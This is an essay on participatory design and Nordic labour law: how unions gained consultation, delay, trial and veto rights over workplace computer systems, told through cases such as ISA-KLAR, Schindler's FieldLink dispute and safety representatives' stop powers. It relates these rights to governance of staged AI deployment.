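# User veto and trial rights over automated systems: the record of participatory design and its bearing on advanced AI

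## What participatory design is, and what counts as a veto

Participatory design is a way of making systems, chiefly computer systems, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help to design it and have some share in the decisions. It began in Norway, Sweden and Denmark in the 1970s, when trade unions and researchers worked together to give employees a say over the computers employers were bringing into workplaces. The term has since spread well beyond the unions, and its meaning has loosened. *Participatory AI* (2025) repeats a current definition in which users, designers and researchers collaborate towards shared goals. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, keeps more of the older meaning and treats participatory design as both a method and a political stance on who should hold power over design.

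Employers and unions can want users involved in design for different reasons. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) lists the usual ones: designers learn more about the work, users form realistic expectations and resist change less, and employees have a democratic right to take part in decisions likely to affect them. An employer can pursue the first two without giving up any power. Bjerknes and Bratteteig therefore separate participation, in which users do some of the development work, from influence, in which users have power to make design decisions, since users can have the first without the second.

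### Why computers became a union matter

Around 1970, Scandinavian unions bargained over wages and working hours but left technology to management, on the assumption that a production problem had one best solution. Kyng (1996), a Danish computer scientist who worked on two of the early projects, recalls in *Users and computers* that discontent on the shop floor was nevertheless growing. Kyng adds that employers were using computers as instruments of control, so that one group planned the work and another carried it out. This split is the core of Taylorism, the management doctrine that divides jobs into narrow tasks and leaves the thinking to planners.

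In 1974 the Swedish State Railways announced a planning system called ISA-KLAR for their repair shops. Project groups asked the repair workers how they did their jobs, and analysts broke the answers into small steps and linked them to a database of standard work times. Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* gives a sample of the output: get tools A and B, go to the carriage, crawl into position, remove the cotter pin, remove the washer and bolt, repeat for the other bolts. A mechanic who followed such a list would no longer choose the order or pace of the work, and in time would not need to know why one order was better than another. Researchers called this loss of skill "deskilling", and it worried them more than the accuracy of the timings, which the local union had first asked them to check.

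*Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) describes similar problems in Norwegian factories, where a production planning system was built in a way that made extra overtime inevitable, and shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but not get any back. These problems came from design decisions rather than from the use of computers as such. A terminal can show a worker the state of an order as easily as it can record it.

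Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian mathematician and computer scientist, created Simula with colleagues as a programming language for simulating how factories and organisations run. From 1965, analysts in Norway and Sweden used it to redesign production. In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, Nygaard recalls that the effects on job content, work intensity and rhythm tended to be bad, because the analyses rested on a Taylorist view of management. He asked for analyses that also looked for the best solution for employees. The people who controlled the money did not take him seriously, and in 1967 he went to the unions.

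Ehn, a Swedish researcher who took part in several of the projects, uses an idea from the Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard to explain why they worked through unions, even though the complaints came from individual mechanics and machinists. In most workplaces employees form an informal "workers' collective", a set of shared norms about how to treat management and what makes a good workmate, which shields each of them from pressure to work faster. But the collective has no formal standing, so it cannot win structural changes, and it only reacts to what management starts. A union can open negotiations and sign agreements. It can also pay for expertise over the years that a computer project takes, which matters because demands about technology are far harder to formulate than a wage claim. This reasoning led to the collective resource approach, the Scandinavian strategy of building up the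 union's own knowledge of technology so that it could negotiate over it.

Unions represented workers imperfectly, as Ehn concedes. Central decisions could be remote from shop-floor experience, and skilled and unskilled workers, or men and women, often wanted different things. Unions also represented fewer people than their supporters suggested. Nygaard put Norwegian unionisation at 80 percent, but *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* reports a steady 53 to 57 percent over four decades, so more than four in ten employees had no vote in the organisations that negotiated over their computers.

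### One interest or two

The sociotechnical approach, a rival to the researchers' own, aimed to design work and technology together so that jobs became more satisfying and output rose. Unions and employers had tried it together in Norway and then in Sweden. According to Ehn, the Swedish experiments soured because employers wanted to solve absenteeism and staff turnover, while unions wanted influence. This difference became clear once the two sides had to agree on actual changes. In 1975 the Swedish Employers' Confederation launched its own strategy, which gave groups on the shop floor more control but left the hierarchy above them unchanged.

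Nygaard (1986), in *Program Development as a Social Activity*, describes the two perspectives behind this quarrel. In the harmony perspective, conflicts at work are misunderstandings that information and conversation will clear up. In the conflict perspective, groups have divergent basic interests, so they can only confront each other, negotiate and reach temporary compromises. Nygaard quotes the Swedish researcher Åke Sandberg, who thought neutrality impossible because "not to choose is to choose the harmony perspective."

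Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who worked in the conflict tradition, find it difficult to tell the two approaches apart in practice, since every project inside a real workplace needed some cooperation from management. But the conflict view requires only that there be some question, such as the pace of work, on which workers and managers could have all the facts and still want different answers. If there are such questions, a right to be heard will not settle them in the workers' favour, so it matters a good deal what else the workers can do.

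### The projects

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union (NJMF) ran the first project to act on these ideas. From 1971 to 1973 it studied computer planning at four companies from the union's side. *The Trade Unions*, by Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), describes the project as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without the employers. DEMOS followed in Sweden from 1975 to 1979, at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and the locomotive repair shop in Örebro, where the local union got ISA-KLAR halted pending an agreement. The Danish project DUE, from 1977 to 1980, aimed to build up the unions' own resources for influencing computer use.

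By then the researchers had found that a local union could object to a system, but the market offered little that was better. UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1984 with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, therefore designed new tools for newspaper page make-up and image processing, though no commercial product came of it. Florence, from 1984 to 1987, built a small system for the daily work of nurses in Norwegian hospital wards. One ward kept using it after the project ended. The nurses judged it useful, although Bjerknes and Bratteteig's *The memoirs of two survivors* reports that they could not fully explain why.

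Bødker and Kyng write that these projects' methods for working with users spread through the field, while the union side faded as the unions grew weaker. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on public-sector AI, dates the change to when the approach reached North American researchers, who turned a political project into a design methodology.

### Four rights, from weakest to strongest

The idea of ranking participation by power comes from American city politics. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes to rank eight kinds of participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is the fourth rung from the bottom. Arnstein's example of its misuse is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials offered a hostile crowd a "vote" by show of hands for or against a health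 clinic. The residents had played no part in drafting the grant proposal, but officials cited the meeting as participation in planning. Arnstein calls this kind of participation an "empty ritual", and "ritual participation" is a good name for any procedure that people can follow to the letter without being able to change the outcome.

Consultation did work in Denver. Local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents, and planners assumed that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The Denver planners had not known this, and nothing suggests that they had much to lose by learning it, whereas the New Haven officials wanted a proposal approved.

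Four levels of participation are enough for a decision about a single system. Suppose a landlord wants to replace the front-door keys of a block of flats with a lock that tenants open by phone.

- *Consultation* is a right to be told and heard, after which the other side decides alone. The landlord writes to the tenants, holds a meeting, listens, and orders the lock.
- A *delay right* is a right to hold up the decision until talks or an inquiry are finished. The landlord cannot order the lock until the tenants' own locksmith has reported, but may then order it whatever the locksmith found.
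- A *trial right* is a right to test the system in real or realistic conditions before adoption, with the result counting in the decision. The lock goes on one staircase for two months, and the landlord has to weigh the number of people it shut out.
- A *veto* is a right to refuse, so that nobody can introduce the system without consent or an outside ruling. The lock stays in its box until the tenants agree or a tribunal overrules them.

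A veto in this sense need not be absolute, since a tribunal or an arbitrator can overrule its holder. But the landlord who wants the lock cannot decide whether the tenants' objections are good enough, which the three weaker rights allow.

A right's practical force depends on more than its rung. Because delay costs money, a landlord who has already booked fitters may concede a good deal to avoid a month's wait. A trial may be worth very little if the landlord is free to interpret the result. Much also depends on what the holders of the right know. Arnstein describes neighbourhood council members who endorsed a new service centre and, having no technical advisers of their own, found out only after the ribbon-cutting that they had not asked the important questions. The Scandinavian answer was the independent investigation, which the affected users run themselves, apart from management's project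 groups. It can strengthen any of the four rights, and without it a veto may go unused because nobody has spotted the reason to use it.

### Whose right, and at what level

Besides the tenants, a home carer, a courier and a visiting grandparent without a smartphone depend on the same lock, and none of them came to the meeting. Nygaard complained in 1986 that the word "users" hid such differences. He distinguished operators, who work in a system and keep it running, from customers, who deal with it for short periods, and from bystanders, whom it affects only indirectly, for instance by consuming scarce resources. "Affected users" is the wider term for people who must work with a system or live with its results, whether or not they chose it.

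The distinction affects who gets a right, and the Scandinavian projects did not always draw it correctly. UTOPIA's partners were skilled graphic workers. Newspapers also employed typists, mostly women, who keyed in the journalists' copy and might have taken over some of the graphic workers' tasks with the new technology. Bjerknes and Bratteteig conclude that the project served the graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men in the composing room. Giving one group a strong right can therefore leave another group no better off, or worse off.

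The level at which people can exercise the right also matters. Gärtner and Wagner (1994) distinguish three arenas in *Systems As Intermediaries*. In a project, designers and users work out a particular system and settle most disputes face to face. At the company level, managers and employee representatives make the rules for all such projects, including who must receive information and which subjects are open to bargaining. At the national level, parliaments, union confederations and employers' federations set the laws and general agreements that every company must follow. For the block of flats, these arenas would be the trial on the staircase, the house rules and the tenancy law.

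A dispute that recurs across projects tends to lead to a demand for company rules, and company rules can become national ones. In Norway, a chemical workers' local at Askim demanded an agreement on computer systems in 1973, its employer signed early in 1974, and the national federations signed one of their own in 1975. But Gärtner and Wagner find that good projects often leave company rules unchanged, and that some innovative laws go unused. In their account, Austrian law required the consent of employee representatives on certain data protection questions before a system ran in a real workplace on real data. This right was strong, but it applied after the designers had made most of their choices, and the two sides could still argue about when a system counted as "introduced".

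In 1992 Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler told participatory design's main conference that the Scandinavian research had had little or no effect on society. Its defenders disagreed. General verdicts like these are hard to test, so it is easier to take one system at a time and ask what the affected users could do, who made the final decision, and whether the procedure changed the system or had become a ritual.

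The same questions apply to advanced AI, which companies increasingly release in stages. At a staged deployment gate, a system must pass a review before it reaches more people or gains more powers. In principle, affected users could hold any of the four rights there, up to a veto. The Scandinavian workers, however, had a union to exercise such rights for them. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* attributes the force of the early projects to the union, whose power did not depend on the institution it was trying to hold to account. Most people affected by a widely released AI model have no common employer and no organisation that could refuse on their behalf.

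## What Nordic law and agreements let workers delay or stop

Between 1974 and 1982, unions in Norway, Sweden and Denmark turned their demands about computers into agreements with employers and, in part, into law. Employees gained the right to be told about new systems, see documents and take part in negotiations, and in Sweden their unions could delay a decision until negotiations ended. None of these national laws and agreements let a union refuse a computer system because its members thought it was bad for them. Safety representatives, whom coworkers elect to look after health and safety, had the closest thing to a general veto, but it covered only immediate danger.

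### The Norwegian data agreements

The local agreement at Askim in 1974 and the national one of April 1975 followed the metalworkers' project of 1971 to 1973. Both covered how employers introduced computer systems but left the choice of system to them. Employers had to tell employees about planned systems early enough for them to comment, and in language that people without technical training could understand. Employee representatives could see the documentation. According to Ehn, the 1975 agreement also let unions appoint "data shop stewards", workplace representatives who specialised in computers.

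These rights depended on one another. A machinist could learn little about how the job would change from a letter announcing a new planning system. The documentation might have shown more, such as whether the system recorded each worker's time, but hardly anyone on a shop floor in 1975 could read it. The data shop steward was a colleague who had time to learn how and could explain the plans to the others and take their objections to management.

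Management could still overrule the objections. Norwegian employers have a right to direct the work (*styringsrett*) wherever no law or agreement limits it. The data agreements limited how employers used that right but left the decision with them, so the union was better prepared but still only consulted. Parts of the agreements later became law. *Participatory Design* (2022), by lecturers at the University of Oslo, traces section 4-2 of the Working Environment Act, on employees' participation in arranging their work, back to them. Because it is a statute, the section also covers workplaces without a union.

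### A consent clause at Schindler

A local union could bargain for more than the national agreement gave, as the lift mechanics at Schindler's Norwegian company did. Their dispute with the company reached Norway's Labour Court in 2020, and the judgment (Arbeidsretten, *AR-2020-18*) records the history in detail.

Schindler's mechanics use a program called FieldLink, which sends them jobs and records what they did and how long it took. The company uses the records to calculate wages and customers' bills. In 2006, before the program was introduced, the mechanics' union club signed an agreement with the company. The company promised not to use the time data to measure individuals and not to show mechanics the planned time for a job. Mechanics could correct their entries at the end of the day or week, and anyone who preferred paper timesheets could keep them. The recording of start and finish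 times was on trial for one year from May 2007. This was a weak trial right, because if either side judged the trial a failure, both had to work on changes, but neither could end the arrangement. Clause 13 went furthest. It gave the club a veto, at least on paper, by barring the company from extending or changing the use of the device, for instance by adding bar codes, without the club's agreement.

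In 2014 the two sides added a committee to follow the program's development and suggest improvements. Its members were the company's FieldLink manager and two mechanics who were expert users, one of them the club's data shop steward. By the employer's count, Schindler made 35 changes between 2015 and 2020 without a written agreement with the club. The two sides disagreed about what this meant for clause 13.

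The dispute that went to court began in 2018 over a planned update called Option 3. The club understood that a mechanic called out to a fault would also have to do any routine inspection that was nearly due, and could not decline. Its chair wrote to the company that algorithms would largely control mechanics' working days within a few years, and that artificial intelligence in lifts would put pressure on their professional judgement. Swedish railway mechanics had also worried about deskilling in 1974, but the lift mechanics faced software that their employer could change every few months.

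The company did not return to the matter until spring 2020, when FieldLink kept freezing as mechanics registered such combined visits. Technicians in the parent group proposed skipping the menu that froze, so that the program would add the inspection automatically unless the mechanic rejected it. The committee found that this worked technically but worried that inspections would come too close together and that the program would divide the hours between the two jobs by a fixed formula. The company then allowed automatic combination only when at least half the planned interval between inspections had passed. The mechanics' representatives therefore changed the update, but they and the club's chair missed the last meeting about it, and on 18 May Schindler rolled it out over the club's objection.

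The mechanics stopped using FieldLink on 25 May. By mid-June the company had electronic time records for only about 15 of its 260 mechanics. It refused to pay for hours that were not in the system, and mechanics walked out on four days that month.

The court ruled on 3 July that the collective refusal to use FieldLink was unlawful. While a Norwegian collective agreement is in force, a peace obligation bars both sides from using industrial action to settle a dispute about what the agreement means. They must negotiate and then go to court. The judges ruled against the refusal without deciding whether clause 13 covered the update, because the 2014 agreement and five years of practice had made the clause's scope unclear. They held that Schindler did not have to wait for a ruling, since it had acted to repair a fault and could reverse the update if it later lost. They also held that Schindler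 had unlawfully withheld the mechanics' pay, because it did so to force an end to the dispute.

The mechanics may have read clause 13 correctly, but they had no right to have their reading followed during the dispute. Norwegian lawyers call the duty to comply in the meantime *resignasjonsplikt*, and here it fell on the workers. The consent clause could perhaps have got the update withdrawn months later, after 260 people had got used to it, but it could not stop the update from being introduced.

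### The Swedish Joint Regulation Act

Swedish law has the opposite rule for some disputes of this kind. The Joint Regulation Act (MBL) took effect in January 1977. The Government of Sweden's *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act* (1976) is an unofficial English translation that includes amendments up to 2021. Ehn recalls that Olof Palme, who had recently been prime minister, called the act the greatest reform in Swedish society since universal suffrage.

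Suppose a warehouse company wants to replace its paper picking lists with a system that tells each worker which shelf to go to next.

1. Under section 11, the company must open negotiations before it decides on a significant change in its activities or in working conditions. It owes this duty to the union with which it has a collective agreement. If the company thinks the change too small to count, the union can demand negotiations itself under section 12.
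2. Under section 18, each side must show the other, on request, any document it relies on in the talks. Section 19 applies all year round. The company must regularly inform the union about production, finances and personnel policy, and let it examine accounts and other documents as far as it needs to in order to protect its members.
3. If the local talks fail, the union can demand a second round with its central organisation under section 14.
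4. Under section 16, the talks are over when a party that has fulfilled its duty to negotiate gives written notice that it is withdrawing. The company may then order the system.

The union can therefore delay the system for two rounds of talks, but if they fail, the employer decides. The employer can also act before the talks are over if it has "extraordinary cause" under section 11 or "special cause" under section 12. An employer that breaks the Act must pay damages, and courts can consider the union's interest in seeing the rules followed as well as its financial loss. The Act gives these rights only to unions, not to individual employees, according to Verksamt's official guidance for businesses, *Trade unions and the Co-Determination in the workplace Act*.

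The Act disappointed many union members, who had expected it to be the decisive step towards democracy at work. The employer kept the last word, and Ehn points to two other gaps. People could disagree about what counted as a major change, and the duty to inform might not cover the early planning of a computer system, when a company was still comparing options. An employer could therefore follow the procedure and still open talks about a system it had in effect already chosen.

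Section 32 was meant to go further. A union that signs an agreement on pay can ask for a second agreement giving employees a share in decisions on hiring, the distribution of work and the running of the business. The two sides may hand some decisions to employee representatives or a joint body. According to Ehn, the drafters chose the number on purpose, to match Article 32 of the Swedish Employers' Confederation's statutes, which required member companies to keep the right of decision in every agreement they signed.

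Where such a co-determination agreement exists, the union has "priority of interpretation" under section 33. If the two sides disagree about what the agreement means, the union's reading applies until a court or other final ruling settles the matter. If a Swedish co-determination agreement had contained a clause like Schindler's, the company would normally have had to follow the mechanics' reading and hold back the update until the dispute was settled.

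An employer may ignore the union's interpretation if the employer has extraordinary cause, or if the interpretation is wrong and the union knows or should know it. A union that insists on an interpretation without any grounds may have to pay damages. The union also cannot carry out a decision in the employer's place, so its right of interpretation is better suited to keeping a system out than to getting one changed.

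A union also needs the agreement first, and the Act provides only that the parties "should" conclude one. Section 44 gives unions some leverage. A union bound by a pay agreement normally may not strike, but if it asked for co-determination rules in the pay talks and did not get them, it generally remains free to take industrial action over them. Even so, the first central agreement in the public sector came in 1978, and private industry had none until 1982. By then, Ehn writes, the unions' push for democracy at work had largely faded.

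Sections 38 to 40 contain a right that the English translation calls a veto, which covers the use of outside labour but not of machines. An employer must often negotiate with the union before bringing in outside labour. If the union's central organisation then declares that the plan may breach the law, the collective agreement or accepted practice in the industry, the employer may not go ahead unless the union lacks grounds. A warehouse union could use this right against a dubious subcontractor that supplied pickers, but not against the system that directed the pickers' steps.

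### Denmark, and what notice achieved

Danish unions negotiated a national technology agreement, which the parties later merged into the general co-operation agreement between the Danish Confederation of Trade Unions and the employers' federation. It required employers to give notice of new technology and discuss it with employees, but gave employees no veto. Kraft and Bansler (1992) write in *The Collective Resource Approach* that joint committees at Scandinavian workplaces discuss local issues and "occasionally determine" them. They add that the ban on strikes while an agreement is in force was strictly enforced. A Danish union branch that failed to get its way in the committee therefore had few lawful ways to press its case.

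Kraft and Bansler collect several Danish studies of what local unions did with their rights. Clausen and Lorentzen followed the introduction of new technology in four cases and found the unions mostly on the defensive. They were unprepared, tried to slow or stop the change, and concentrated on saving jobs, over which they had little influence. Clausen and Langaa Jensen found that local unions lacked knowledge and time, and that their work often depended on one or two enthusiasts. Management usually involved employees after it had made the important decisions. Some unions were more interested in winning members from rival unions than in how their workplaces used the technology.

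Four cases are a small sample, and Kraft and Bansler had reason to dwell on the disappointments because they were arguing that the collective resource approach had failed. But the complaint about timing matches Ehn's criticism of the Swedish Act. Clausen and Langaa Jensen trace the problem to local unions' difficulty in identifying clear "decision points" at which to put demands to management. A company that buys a computer system hires a consultant, describes its needs, visits suppliers and signs a contract, and each step narrows the choices at the next. A right to notice before "the decision" works less well when the decision is spread over several steps.

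At Schindler the difficulty arose after the system was in use. None of the 35 changes amounted to a new system, and the company could present the disputed update as a fault repair. A duty to negotiate before significant changes may never apply to a program that changes a little at a time. A clause covering any change, like the Schindler mechanics', solves this, but someone must then agree to dozens of minor repairs. The mechanics' committee handled these well enough until one affected how the mechanics worked.

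A lack of resources also limited what these rights could achieve. Kraft and Bansler report that in 1985 half of Denmark's 6,932 manufacturing companies employed fewer than 20 people. A company that small would struggle to spare anyone for weeks to study a computer system, whatever documents the employer had to hand over.

### The right to stop dangerous work

Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 gave employees' representatives the power to stop work without first having to argue their case. The rule is now in section 6-3, which the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority (Arbeidstilsynet) gives in English in *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*. A safety representative may halt work if they consider that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nothing else can avert it. The work stays halted until the authority has decided whether it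 may continue.

*Safety Representative*, guidance from Norway's labour inspection authority (Arbeidstilsynet), explains the procedure for stopping dangerous work. The representative tells the employer at once that the work has stopped and why, and may stop only as much of it as the danger requires. If a roof is unsafe, for example, only the work on the roof stops. If the representative and the employer find a solution, work resumes without the authority's involvement. Otherwise, either can call in the authority, and the employer must wait for its decision. Representatives act for all employees, including those outside the union, and for hired-in workers.

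A representative who stops work after overestimating the danger owes the employer nothing, but one who does so to protest a management plan that endangers nobody may have to pay damages. The drafters evidently expected representatives to hesitate, since an unnecessary stop can cost a company a great deal, so they removed the financial risk of honest mistakes. Neither the Schindler mechanics nor a Swedish union claiming priority of interpretation had such broad protection.

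A case from July 2026 shows how the power works when an employer disagrees. Offshore workers had reported severe discomfort, and in some cases ringing in the ears, after flights in AW189 helicopters. The chief safety representative at the oil company Vår Energi halted passenger flights in them on 6 July, the day they were due to resume after work to reduce the noise. The company asked Havtil (2026), the regulator for Norway's offshore industry, to lift the stop. Havtil explained that the representative needs only to believe that the danger is immediate, while the regulator must decide whether it objectively is. It lifted the stop because anyone could avoid the danger by opting to travel in a different type of helicopter.

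The safety representatives had objected that an opt-out leaves each worker to judge a health risk alone. Havtil agreed that the opt-out did not remove the noise, but the legal question was whether the danger was immediate and unavoidable. Havtil did make its decision conditional on the company offering everybody alternative transport. The stop was short, but it gave each worker a right to refuse the helicopter, and the company could not simply withdraw that right. The chief safety representative had first described the stop as an act of solidarity with colleagues at other companies, then took the remark back. Havtil replied that section 6-3 does not cover sympathy actions. In a parallel case at the oil company Equinor, Havtil (2026) also lifted the stop.

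There seems to be no published case of a safety representative using this power against software, and the legal test makes one unlikely. Arbeidstilsynet accepts a stop when a short exposure can cause harm that appears only years later, as with asbestos, but not when only long exposure is harmful, because there is time to deal with that in other ways. Most of the harms employees have feared from computer systems, such as a faster pace, constant monitoring and the gradual loss of a skill, build up over months or years. The danger must also threaten employees, so section 6-3 does not cover a nurse's fear that a new record system will mix up patients' prescriptions. A program that moved a crane over people's heads could probably meet the test.

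When software harms workers slowly, they can get a remedy through the labour inspection authority. In Norway, inspectors from the authority, Arbeidstilsynet, visited the surgical clinic at St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim and heard that staff were overloaded and that a new record system, Helseplattformen, had made this worse. Arbeidstilsynet gave notice that it would order the hospital to correct the failings it had found. Such an order requires the employer to fix the working conditions, but the system stays in use in the meantime.

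Sweden has a similar division. According to *Vad är en skyddsorganisation?*, a guide from the union Fackförbundet ST, a safety representative can stop work when there is acute danger to employees' health, and only the national Work Environment Authority can lift the stop. For other problems, the representative first asks the employer to act. If that fails, the representative can send the authority its form *Request according to 6 chapter 6a § AML regarding injunction or ban*, and the authority decides whether to order a change or a ban. This route could suit software better than a stop, since it doesn't require an emergency.

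### The instruments compared

The table shows who holds each right. The "who decides" column shows who makes the final decision when the two sides cannot agree.

| Instrument | Who must be told | When | Who can delay | Who can stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian data agreement, 1975 | Employees and their shop stewards | While the system is still a plan | Nobody, beyond the time for comment | Nobody | Employer |
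| Schindler's local agreement, 2006 | The mechanics' union club | Before any change in use | Nobody, while the clause's meaning is in dispute | The club, on paper | Labour Court |
| Swedish Act, sections 11–16 | The union with a collective agreement | Before a significant change | The union, for two rounds of talks | Nobody | Employer |
| Swedish co-determination agreement, sections 32–33 | The union that signed it | As the agreement provides | The union, until a final ruling | Nobody, unless the agreement provides it | Whoever the agreement names; a court settles its meaning |
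| Swedish Act, sections 38–40 (outside labour only) | The union with a collective agreement | Before the employer brings the labour in | The union | The union's central organisation, if it has grounds | A court, if the employer disputes the grounds |
| Danish technology and co-operation agreements | Employee representatives | Before introduction | Nobody, beyond the time for discussion | Nobody | Employer |
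| Norwegian right to stop dangerous work | Employer | As soon as work stops | Safety representative | Safety representative, in immediate danger | Labour Inspection Authority, or Havtil offshore |

German works councils, by contrast, can withhold consent to some computer systems and leave an arbitration body to settle the dispute. Nordic unions could get a similar right only by negotiating for it, as the Schindler mechanics tried to do.

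### What current agreements provide on AI

In November 2025 Norway's main trade union confederation, LO, and main employers' confederation, NHO, renegotiated the Basic Agreement that underlies most of their collective agreements. LO and NHO's *Protokoll fra forhandlingene om revisjon av Hovedavtalen LO-NHO* (2025) lists the changes for 2026 to 2029. AI does not appear among them, and the parties left the Basic Agreement's supplement on technology unchanged. They did revise a paragraph on co-operation, which says employees are to have real influence and contribute to productivity and to restructuring that secures innovation.

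AI comes under wording that dates back to the data agreements. NHO and NFO's agreement for aircraft technicians, *Rammeavtale om teknologisk utvikling og datamaskinbaserte systemer*, covers the design, introduction and use of computer-based systems in production, administration and management. That is broad enough to include a language model that writes maintenance reports. NHO and NITO's agreement for engineers, *Hovedavtale mellom NHO NITO, 2026-2029* (2026), has one chapter on technology and another on monitoring. NKF's agreement for Norway's folk high schools (residential colleges without exams), *Hovedavtale/Parallellavtale 2026-2029* (2026), still has a section headed "computer-based systems".

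Some Norwegian negotiators discussed the difficulties of introducing AI in April 2024, according to an agreement published by HK, a union for shop and office workers. The parties assigned a joint committee to write a note on how employers and unions should co-operate on AI locally. Such a note may help shop stewards know what to ask for, but it gives them no new power to delay or refuse a system.

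Sweden's Joint Regulation Act has general rules that require employers to negotiate with unions over significant changes to people's work, including those caused by an AI system. Swedish safety representatives can also raise a poor system during a safety inspection. The first question in a checklist for these inspections, from Suntarbetsliv's *Stöd för verksamheten* (2026), is whether digital systems support employees in their most important tasks. The result is an action plan with a deadline and a responsible person. In Denmark, the corresponding general rule is the duty to discuss new technology under the co-operation agreement.

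The revised Norwegian Basic Agreement may matter more to AI for its terms on access to decision-makers than for its wording on technology. LO and NHO agreed that shop stewards should be able to meet managers at the level where decisions are actually made, and they set up a committee on co-operation in corporate groups, with a deadline at the end of 2026. FieldLink came from Schindler's parent group, and when the mechanics wanted a setting changed, the Norwegian FieldLink manager had to ask the group's technicians what was possible. A Norwegian employer that licenses an AI model from a foreign developer has even less control over the model, and neither the shop stewards nor the safety representatives have any right to negotiate with the developer.

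## How a local union halted a planning system: independent investigation in Norway and Sweden

Norwegian shop stewards could read the documents for a planned computer system, and Swedish unions could delay one while they negotiated. Neither right helped much if the union could not say what was wrong with the system. Managers came to the talks after months of work with their own analysts, and a union that had done no work of its own could only react to what they presented. Nygaard wrote in 1986 that despite their laws and agreements, Norwegian employees had only as much influence as their unions' strength and competence gave them. Kyng adds that a union that wants to take part in management's design work first needs to build up its own knowledge, alongside management's project but independently of it.

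In the late 1960s, a group of Norwegian trade unionists considered sending shop stewards on computer courses and decided against it. The group's members came from engineering shops, chemical plants, transport, offices, hotels and the public sector, and Nygaard was the only researcher among them. They thought that the courses for programmers, engineers and managers reflected the purposes of the people who wrote them, and that unionists who absorbed the material uncritically would "brainwash" themselves. A textbook on production planning, for example, might cover how to cut the idle time between two jobs, but not who would see the times or what they would do with them. The group wanted an account of computers that started from safe jobs, decent wages and workers' influence. Nobody had written one, so the group decided that it needed a research project.

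### The metalworkers change their plan

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union (NJMF) decided at its convention to apply for public money to study planning, control and data processing from the workers' point of view. It wanted the study done by the Norwegian Computing Center, the research institute where Nygaard worked. The national research council passed the application to its mechanical industry committee, which had its offices in the building of that industry's employers' association. According to Nygaard, people there tried to take control of the project, but the union got its money. The employers also agreed to give the project team access to the planning and computer systems of four companies.

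The team had two researchers and two members of the union's national staff. A steering committee oversaw them, and the local unions at the four companies served as reference groups. The team presented its plan in spring 1971. The researchers would examine the companies' planning systems, ask union members what they wanted from such systems, and work out how to change the systems accordingly. Guidelines for system design and union policy would follow. The steering committee, the local unions and the union's national board all liked the plan.

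Over the summer Nygaard became uneasy about the plan without at first knowing why. He eventually concluded that it would produce some reports and two well-informed researchers but teach the local unions nothing that helped them act. The interviews would also be of limited value, because members who knew little about the systems could not say much about what they wanted. Ehn traces the mistake to the team's copying the way consultants study a company for its managers. Those consultants can hand over a report and leave because managers have clear goals and decades of practice in acting on such advice. Unions had neither where computers were concerned. Ehn has also said that the project's early reports went unused, whereas Nygaard recalls foreseeing the problem.

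The researchers went back to the steering committee and asked to start again, with a new definition of success. Results would now be "actions carried out by the trade unions" at local or national level, as part of the project or because of it. The researchers insisted that the committee vote on this, and it agreed unanimously.

Under the new plan the local unions chose the problems and the researchers assisted them. Around 30 members took part at each company, in groups of six to eight. Each group began with a problem at work that every member knew, tried to analyse it, and looked for new knowledge when it got stuck. It could call on outside consultants and company specialists. The members largely wrote their own reports and presented them to the rest of the local union, which voted on important decisions in the ordinary way. The groups met at least twice a week for two to three hours, so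 the members at each company together spent at least 120 hours a week in meetings. Between meetings they also drafted proposals and tried out arguments on colleagues.

Nygaard reports that one local union studied a computer system for production control and got the company to modify it in several important ways. This was probably the on-line production information system that Ehn lists among the groups' subjects, which the company was still developing at the time, when changes are easiest to make. Nygaard does not describe the modifications, and he regretted that the researchers never published a full account of the project in English. The other groups worked on a policy programme for the local union, a plan to reorganise a main assembly line, and the lessons of taking part in planning a new factory. The first data agreements also grew out of the project. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in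 *User Participation*, add textbooks and vocational courses on technology to the results.

The modified production control system is the project's clearest case of users changing a particular computer system. That change took a large effort. Nygaard had meant only to supervise the project but worked on it full time for nearly three years, after colleagues warned him that if it failed there would never be another like it.

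### Örebro: two years in management's project groups

The best-documented case of a union halting a computer system comes from one of the four workplaces in DEMOS, a Swedish project that adopted the Norwegian method. In 1974 the central administration of the Swedish State Railways told the State Employees' Union that it would introduce the planning system ISA-KLAR in several workshops. These included the locomotive repair shop in Örebro, in central Sweden, where management also wanted to test the system. The union there had ended piecework, or pay by the job. Management hoped that ISA-KLAR would help it redesign the workplace, with a computer issuing the work orders and the detailed steps for each repair.

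Management set up project groups to prepare the system and gave the union at least one seat in each. Formally this was user participation, and it lasted two years. The union's representatives could comment while the groups broke repairs down into timed steps, but the groups never discussed whether a computer should plan the work in this way. Rune Karlsson, a trade unionist from the shop, recalled at a seminar of DEMOS veterans in March 2008 that the system was supposed to let people do the repairs without any training, just by following the computer's lists. The seminar record is in the same volume as Ilshammar and Klein (2009), *Tillbaka till framtiden*.

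By early 1976 the local union was dissatisfied with how little influence and information it had, and it turned to the DEMOS researchers. The researchers would work with the union only if its members voted for it at a meeting. The meeting was friendly and the members agreed. Ehn told the seminar he learned only later that the union had more or less ordered people to attend, and that its leaders had not understood a word of the researchers' slides but had found the researchers likeable enough to deserve a chance.

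In March 1976 the union set up its own 14-member investigation group, drawn from across the work teams and separate from management's project groups. The group reported to the board of the local union branch, which did the negotiating. The researchers gave technical advice and helped to organise the study.

The union first asked the researchers only to check ISA-KLAR's timings, which would have led to a more accurate ISA-KLAR. In early discussions the members came to share the researchers' worry about deskilling, and they widened the investigation to how the shop should plan its production. They asked how the system would affect their work, pay and working environment, and what position the union should take on it. They also ran evening study circles with material the researchers supplied. Karlsson remembered that every part of the workshop took part and that it was not hard to get people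 to come.

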